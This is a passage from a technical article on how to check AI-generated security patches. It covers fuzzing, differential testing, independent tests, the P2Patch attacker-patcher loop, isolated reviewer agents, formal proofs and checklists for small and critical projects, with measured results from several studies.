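With another 246 human fixes, the audit could estimate the difference between the two groups to within about 7 points. Patches from the same project tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so several from one project provide less evidence than the same number from different projects. Siddiq and colleagues' collection reduces this problem because its 1,293 security PRs come from 520 projects, 62 percent of which contributed only one. But it contains only 506 vulnerability fixes, of which maintainers merged at most about 270. A full audit would use nearly all of the merged fixes. They date from 2024 and 2025, so an audit of current agents would need a new list.

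A smaller audit can still rule out a high defect rate. If 5 percent of merged patches were defective, a random sample of 60 would contain no defects only 4.6 percent of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Finding none would therefore put the rate below about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

That limit covers only defects that the examiners can find within the budget. To estimate how many they miss, the organisers could mix in old fixes with known gaps, such as the 2016 version of plexus-utils. If examiners catch 80 percent of the known gaps and find defects in 16 percent of the merged patches, the true defect rate is probably nearer 20 percent.

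Auditing merged patches shows what share of them are correct, but to estimate *f*, the share of wrong patches that maintainers merge, the examiners must also test a random sample of rejected patches in the same way. Suppose maintainers merge 54 of every 100 patches, and the audit finds that 80 percent of the merged patches and 40 percent of the rejected ones are correct. Then about 43 merged and 18 rejected patches are correct, and about 11 merged and 28 rejected ones are wrong. Maintainers therefore merged about 43 of the 61 correct patches (*s* ≈ 0.70) and 11 of the 39 wrong ones (*f* ≈ 0.28).

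Any defect found in a merged patch would be a vulnerability in software that people are using, so the examiners would have to report it privately and wait for a fix before publishing the details.

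## Ways to check a security patch beyond review

The attacks in such an audit would be more useful before the merge, when a wrong patch can be revised instead of leaving users exposed. The most useful checks rely on inputs, tests or people that were not involved in writing the patch.

### Attack variants from a fuzzer

To fuzz around a known attack, a project needs the PoC, a copy of the program built with a sanitizer, and a *harness* (a small program that passes each input to the code under test). The fuzzer makes many small changes to the PoC, runs the unpatched program on each version, and keeps the versions that still crash it. The patched program must then run on all of them without crashing. In the picture library, the fuzzer would start from the file with 300 colours and soon produce files with 260 or 290, which would expose a patch that set the limit at 299.

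Wang and colleagues measured how many more wrong patches this catches. They ran the fuzzer AFL++ for 12 hours on each of their 178 vulnerabilities and replayed the resulting attacks against patches that had already stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests. Security researchers then read the surviving patches from two of the agents, Codex and Kumushi, to see whether each one repaired the cause or only a symptom.

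| Agent | Passed PoC and tests | Failed on a fuzzed variant | Survived, but fixed only a symptom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PatchAgent | 154 | 26 (17%) | not judged |
| Codex | 174 | 21 (12%) | 34 |
| Kumushi | 175 | 23 (13%) | 23 |

If the researchers judged the patches correctly, fuzzing caught 21 of Codex's 55 faulty patches (38 percent) and 23 of Kumushi's 46 (50 percent). Thirteen of the faulty Codex patches that fuzzing missed were guards at the crash site, like the one in mruby. A patch that fixes only the symptom isn't always exploitable, so fuzzing may have caught a larger share of the dangerous patches than these figures suggest. Fuzzing can also reject a good patch, because a mutated input sometimes triggers a bug the patch wasn't meant to fix.

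Twelve hours of computing per bug is a lot for a volunteer's laptop, but it takes almost none of the volunteer's own time. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a person takes 16 minutes to review one patch. Much shorter runs are also useful. In PatchBench, ten-minute runs produced dozens of new attacks for a typical flaw.

Fuzzing of this kind works only for flaws that make a program crash or set off a sanitizer. The faulty path check in plexus-utils did neither, since it let the library write a file to the wrong place without an error. A fuzzer also struggles with structured files, because a random change usually produces a file that the program rejects before it reaches the faulty code. *ContraFix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead has an agent write a script for each file format. The script changes meaningful fields, such as a length in a video file, and keeps the headers and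 checksums valid. The system also records whether each new input reaches the code around the flaw, because otherwise a file rejected at the first byte would look like an attack that the patch had stopped.

### Comparing outputs on harmless inputs

A patch can block attacks but also reject harmless inputs, as an image library would if it refused every file. To catch this, someone has to run the old and new versions on harmless inputs and compare the outputs.

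In the ContraFix study, a system running the small model GPT-5-mini produced 184 patches that stopped the PoC and every crashing variant the system had made, and that passed the regression tests. Two software engineering researchers read the patches without knowing which system had written each one. They judged 107 correct (58 percent) and 44 incomplete (24 percent). The other 33 (18 percent) removed the flaw by rejecting or changing valid behaviour. A competing system running GPT-5.2 produced 150 patches that passed the benchmark's checks, but 81 of them damaged valid behaviour.

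One of the 33 involved a flaw in OpenJPEG, an image library. The header of one of its input formats gives a width, a height and a maximum value, which may be on one line or spread over several. The patch rejected any file without all three on the current line. This stopped the attack, but it also made the library reject valid files whose headers spread the values over several lines. Testing the patch on a single valid file with a three-line header would have exposed the mistake.

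The most informative harmless inputs are those that come closest to triggering the flaw. ContraFix looks for pairs of inputs that run through the same code, only one of which triggers the flaw. For another mruby flaw, it found that a call with 62 arguments stayed within the available memory and a call with 63 reached the end of it. ContraFix uses such pairs to work out which limit a patch should enforce. The harmless input in each pair can also be used to test the patch, because a patch that breaks the call with 62 arguments is too strict.

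A maintainer's comparison is harder than PatchBench's because no known good fix exists before a merge. The maintainer can compare the patch only with the old, vulnerable program. Some differences will be improvements, because the old program may have handled certain inputs wrongly without crashing. Someone has to read each difference and decide whether it is an improvement, and this takes the most effort.

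Unreliable tests add false alarms. Iranmanesh and colleagues reduce them by rerunning any failed test on the unpatched program and counting the failure against the patch only if the unpatched program still passes. The comparison can't reveal damage to features that none of the inputs use.

### Tests by someone who didn't write the patch

Someone who knows what the software should do can write tests without looking at the patch. The tester needs the vulnerability report and a source for the intended behaviour, such as a file format's documentation. These tests can catch an incomplete fix or an overly strict one. In the study by Le and colleagues, tests that developers had written alongside their own fixes rejected a third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that had stopped the PoC.

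Some agents now write tests as part of the repair. OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* describes a workflow in which Codex confirms the problem, proposes a small patch, adds regression tests and checks that legitimate behaviour still works. Those steps should catch coding slips but are less likely to catch a misunderstanding. An agent that wrongly believes the format allows only 255 colours can write that number into both the patch and the test.

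Independent tests can be wrong too. *CVE-Bench* reports that five of its security tests rejected valid repairs that differed from the expected one, and that correcting these tests raised each model's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points. Older tests can also require the flawed behavior. Liu and colleagues examined 59 failures on a second benchmark and found ten patches that agreed with the developers' fix but failed because an old test expected the program to accept malformed input silently.

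A tester can avoid some of these disputes by checking the result instead of the method. For plexus-utils, a test could unpack an archive and look for files outside the intended directory. Any correct repair would pass, whatever error message it printed.

### P2Patch: attack the patch, then repair it again

The checks so far use a fixed set of inputs or tests. Iranmanesh and colleagues built P2Patch so that the attacks respond to each new version of the patch. One agent, the attacker, builds a working exploit, and another, the patcher, repairs the program. The attacker then studies the repaired program and looks for another way to reach the same flaw. In outline:

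```
find an exploit e0 that works on the original program    (up to 3 tries)
E = {e0}
patch until e0 no longer works                           (up to 3 checks)

repeat up to 4 times:
    the attacker proposes a new exploit e for the patched program
    if there is no proposal, or e does not work: leave the loop
    add e to E
    patch until neither e nor e0 works                   (up to 3 checks)

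run every exploit in E again; if any works, reject the patch
patch until e0 does not work and no test has regressed   (up to 3 checks)
```

The set E keeps every confirmed bypass, so each later version of the patch must block all of them. If the patcher uses up its checks at any stage, the system rejects the patch.

For plexus-utils, the procedure might start with the archive entry `../escape.txt` as e₀. If the patcher added the project's 2016 check, which compares the beginnings of the two paths, the attacker could then propose `../target_EVIL/f`, which would still work. The patcher would then have to add the missing separator, and every later version would have to refuse both entries.

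A control program, rather than either agent, decides whether an exploit works. It runs the exploit and records that the exploit worked, that the patch blocked it, or that the run was inconclusive. A timeout or failed build counts as inconclusive and doesn't count as a block, so an agent can't get credit for stopping an attack by breaking the build. The control program also undoes any change the attacker makes to the product's code and any change the patcher makes to the exploits.

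The last line of the published procedure can change the program again to repair a broken test, but then reruns only e₀. That change could reopen a bypass that an earlier round had closed, so a project that adopts the method should rerun every exploit in E after the final edit.

### What P2Patch achieved on 101 vulnerabilities

The researchers tested P2Patch on 60 Java and 41 C and C++ vulnerabilities, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both agents. The agents received a description of each flaw and its location, but not its public identifier, the official fix or web access.

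In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacker found a new working exploit after the patch had blocked the first one, and it found 68 new exploits in total. The chance of finding another didn't fall as the patches improved. It was 41 percent in the first round, 37 in the second, 53 in the third and 50 in the fourth, although only eight runs reached the fourth. P2Patch rejects an exact repeat of an earlier attack, but it doesn't check whether a new exploit is the old one in a different encoding. The 41 percent is therefore an upper limit on how often the attacker found a different route.

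The table shows the average share of held-out attacks that the final patches blocked. Neither agent had seen these attacks. A vulnerability counts as zero if the system produced no acceptable patch for it.

| Held-out attacks | One repair attempt, no exploit | With the first exploit | With the attack rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Those the official fix stops (101 vulnerabilities) | 78.1% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
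| Those the official fix misses (40 vulnerabilities) | 42.1% | 47.1% | 62.5% |

Giving the patcher a working exploit made no statistically significant difference in either row. The attack rounds made a significant difference in both rows and did not lower the score for any vulnerability. This fits the argument about reused evidence, since the patcher learns mostly about one path from the first exploit, while each later exploit exposes something the patch has missed.

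On the attacks that the official fix stops, P2Patch scored the same as the single attempt for 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities, better for 17 and worse for three. It cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for the single attempt, or about $12 extra for each net improvement. Nearly all of the improvement on these attacks came in the first two rounds, so a project with little money could stop there.

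The choice of model also mattered. With GLM 5.2 in both roles, the attacker found a bypass in 47 percent of runs. The final patches blocked 92.1 percent of the attacks that the official fix stops and 79.5 percent of those it misses, at a cost of $2.43 per vulnerability. DeepSeek V4 Flash came within three points of Claude Haiku 4.5 on both measures for $0.54.

### Why failing to find a bypass is not proof

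P2Patch accepted its first patch for a flaw in Hutool, a Java library, because its attacker found no way around the patch. However, four of the five held-out attacks that the official fix stops still worked against it. The first exploit had used one route for writing files outside the intended directory, and the patcher had closed only that route. The single-attempt patch, made without an exploit to focus on, blocked four of the five attacks.

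Hutool was an extreme case but not the only one. Of the 98 patches that P2Patch accepted, 22 let through at least one held-out attack that the official fix stops. The attacker was still finding bypasses when the rounds ran out in only four of the 101 runs, so in at least 18 of the 22 cases it had stopped finding them even though a held-out attack still worked.

The value of a failed search depends on how good the searcher is. Suppose a correct patch never produces a bypass, and let *q* be the chance that the attacker finds one when the patch has a gap. A search that finds nothing then multiplies the odds that the patch is complete by

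1 / (1 − q)

If two thirds of patches are complete before the search, a failed search with *q* = 0.5 raises that share to 80 percent, and one with *q* = 0.9 raises it to 95 percent. No value of *q* below 1 gives certainty. A team can estimate its own *q* by running the attacker on old fixes that later turned out to be incomplete.

*q* is likely to be lower when the attacker and the patcher run on the same model, as they did in these experiments, because the model may overlook the same route in both roles. The held-out attacks are a finite set written by people, so a patch that blocks them all may still have a gap.

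### Reviewer agents kept apart from the author

A human or machine that writes a wrong patch can still explain it convincingly. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore withholds the explanation from the agent that reviews the patch.

The system first investigates the flaw with three agents that work separately. One traces how an attacker's input reaches the dangerous code, one builds a reproducer, and one lists the inputs that a repair must block and the legitimate ones it must still accept. A fourth agent checks their findings, partly by rerunning the reproducer. It doesn't count agreement between agents as evidence, and it treats a claim as unconfirmed if it appears only in the vulnerability report.

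The system turns the findings into a table of test cases with expected results before any agent writes a patch. A new agent writes the patch and runs every case. The reviewer then sees the findings, the completed table and the changed lines, but none of that agent's reasoning. Even if the patch passes every case, the reviewer must also conclude that it removes the cause of the vulnerability before approving it, because the system wrote the cases and may have left some out.

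Shi and colleagues used 230 vulnerabilities in Go, Python and JavaScript to compare the full system with versions in which a single agent did more of the work. All the systems used GLM 5.2, and a task counted as solved if the patch passed hidden tests.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| One agent does everything | 140 (60.9%) |
| Several agents investigate, one patches and checks | 156 (67.8%) |
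| One agent investigates, several patch and check | 159 (69.1%) |
| Several agents at both stages | 168 (73.0%) |

The system solved 12 more tasks with a separate patching stage than when one agent handled patching. That stage also has its own coordinator, so the reviewer's isolation may account for only part of the gain. Measuring how much would require an experiment that changes only what the reviewer can see. The hidden tests also don't show how many wrong patches the reviewer approved.

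The system helped most with flaws where the hard part is deciding what to allow, such as faulty permission checks. It showed no advantage with flaws that let an attacker make a server send requests, probably because the test environment had no network where those requests could be observed. It also solved none of the few tasks that required changes to four or more files. Its findings describe a single cause and a single path to it, which suits a local flaw better than one spread across a program.

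A separate reviewer that uses the same model as the author can still make the same mistakes as the author. Even Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted nearly half of the wrong Django patches. It is therefore reasonable to use a separate reviewer alongside attacks and tests, but not instead of them.

### What a proof guarantees

Every check so far samples inputs. *Formal verification* can cover all of them. Someone writes a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do or must never do, and then a mathematical proof that the code satisfies it. A proof checker, itself a program, verifies each step. For a program P, a property S and a size limit *n*, a typical result has the form

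for every input x with |x| ≤ n, running P on x satisfies S.

Such proofs used to take far too much work for most open-source projects. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

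One of the results guarantees that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. No amount of fuzzing could match that guarantee. But it doesn't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, functions that the test programs never call, or harm other than memory errors.

The three faulty patches for the picture library show how this applies to a security fix. Suppose a project tries to prove that its patched library has no memory errors.

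| Fault in the patch | Result of the attempted proof |
|---|---|
| Checks only one of the two functions that read colours | Fails, if the test program opens animated pictures |
| Releases the same memory twice | Fails, if the test program includes the caller's cleanup |
| Refuses pictures with exactly 256 colours | Succeeds |

The last patch passes because refusing a valid picture isn't a memory error. To catch this fault, the specification would also have to require the library to open every valid picture, and someone would have to define "valid" exactly.

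A specification can also contain the same mistake as the patch. The plexus-utils developers could have specified in 2016 that the full path of every unpacked file must begin with the path of the intended directory. Their code met that specification, so a proof would have succeeded, but attackers could still have written to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL`. The correct specification requires the file to be inside the directory. Checking a specification therefore takes the same knowledge as checking a patch, although the specification is usually shorter and a project can reuse it for later changes.

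A second survey, *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), identifies two older obstacles: accurate mathematical models of real programs are hard to build, and the number of possible program states can grow too large to check. Wang and colleagues ran into practical problems with a related tool, KLEE, which explores many paths through a program by treating its inputs as unknowns. When they tested a repair system that relies on it, KLEE compiled on 68 of their 178 targets and produced usable output for five. The 123 libraries show that AI is making proofs much easier to write, but they don't show what share of wrong security patches a proof would stop. That share depends on how many of the mistakes violate the property that someone chose to prove.

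### Advice from OpenSSF and Anthropic

On 20 October, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) announced a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. In it, Wheeler and other contributors tell developers not to presume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. They warn about incomplete fixes, new vulnerabilities and broken behaviour, and say that blocking an exploit isn't a full repair. They also give tips for verifying fixes but say that these are not guarantees.

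Its most useful distinction for planning is between local and complex repairs. AI can be especially good at fixing one line or a few adjacent lines once someone has told it what needs fixing. It is weakest when a complete repair depends on local context or on several parts of the program. Maintainers can use this distinction to decide which patches need the more demanding checks, as long as they judge by how far the flaw extends and not by the length of the patch.

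In 1Password's account of its patching study, Anthropic recommended verifying patches by running code instead of inspecting it, and keeping experts in the software as the final reviewers while models have their current abilities. Anthropic sells one of the models that did badly in the study, but both recommendations have independent support.

Running the code finds mistakes that people miss when reading it, as the fuzzing and P2Patch results show. Experts are still needed because some weaknesses don't make any test fail. More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as closing the flaw without adding another were fragile. They blocked the attacker's route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. Such a patch can withstand every known attack and then fail when a later change opens a new route. A reviewer who knows the program can ask for the operation itself to be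 removed.

Human review also caught many problems in one of the P2Patch experiments. Two reviewers, who didn't know which model had written each patch, examined every patch that had passed the automatic checks for unintended changes, weakened security code, deleted tests and new risks. They rejected one of 99 patches from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 of 92 from GPT-5.6-luna, so one model's good record doesn't mean that another model's patches can go unread.

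In 1Password's study, a patch attempt cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. These averages include automatic validation, but not the time needed to confirm that the patch closes the flaw and preserves the program's behaviour.

### An order of checks for a small project

A volunteer with little time should start with the checks that cost minutes and finish with the one that takes the most concentration.

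1. Run the patch's new test on the old code. If it passes there, it says nothing about the fix.
2. Before reading the patch, write one test for the largest legitimate input and one for the smallest forbidden one. For the picture library, these are files with 256 and 257 colours. Writing them first keeps the patch's assumptions out of the tests.
3. Search the code for other places that handle the same data, and ask the submitter to explain any that the patch leaves alone.
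4. If the flaw causes a crash and the project has a harness, fuzz from the PoC for at least ten minutes.
5. Have an agent attack the patched program for two rounds, preferably with a different model from the one that wrote the patch.
6. Read the changed lines and the functions that call them, with the results of the other checks at hand.

For a flaw confined to a few lines, a maintainer could reasonably skip the fifth step. Projects that already work with Google's OSS-Fuzz can automate part of the checking through OSS-CRS, an open-source framework for running bug-finding and bug-fixing systems. According to OpenSSF, it lets a project cap each system's computing power and spending on language models.

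### An order of checks for a critical project

A project that millions of people depend on should do all of this with more time and people. It also needs to know how well its checks work, so it should start testing them before any patch arrives.

1. Test the checks themselves on old flaws. 1Password has released its tools so that teams can run them on vulnerabilities they have already fixed, and Meta (2025) offers AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 C and C++ flaws with verified fixes. Old incomplete fixes are especially useful for estimating *q*.
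2. Give the tests to someone who hasn't seen the patch, and have that person write down what the software must continue to accept as well as what it must refuse.
3. Fuzz for 12 hours or more, and compare the old and new versions on a large collection of real inputs.
4. Attack the patch with at least two different models until neither finds anything new, then have a human expert try.
5. For code that reads untrusted data, prove the absence of memory errors, and have a second person review the specification.
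6. Let an expert who knows the code make the final decision, using a record of every check.
7. After the last edit, however small, run all the attacks and tests again.

Researchers have measured these steps very unevenly.

| Step | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing from the PoC | Rejects 12 to 17 percent of patches that passed the PoC and tests |
| Tests written by the developers | Reject a third of one model's PoC-stopping patches, some of them perhaps wrongly |
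| Comparing outputs | Accurate against a known good fix; not measured against the old version |
| Rounds of attack | Improve patches inside P2Patch; not measured on patches sent in by outsiders |
| Separate reviewer agent | Measured only together with other changes |
| Searching for similar code | No detection rate, although missed copies are a known cause of incomplete fixes |
| Proof of a security property | No detection rate for wrong patches |

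The two sequences are also untested as a whole. The separate results can't be added together, because the checks may catch some of the same faults, as tests and review do. To measure what each step adds, researchers would have to run the full sequence on patches with known faults and count the faults that only that step catches.
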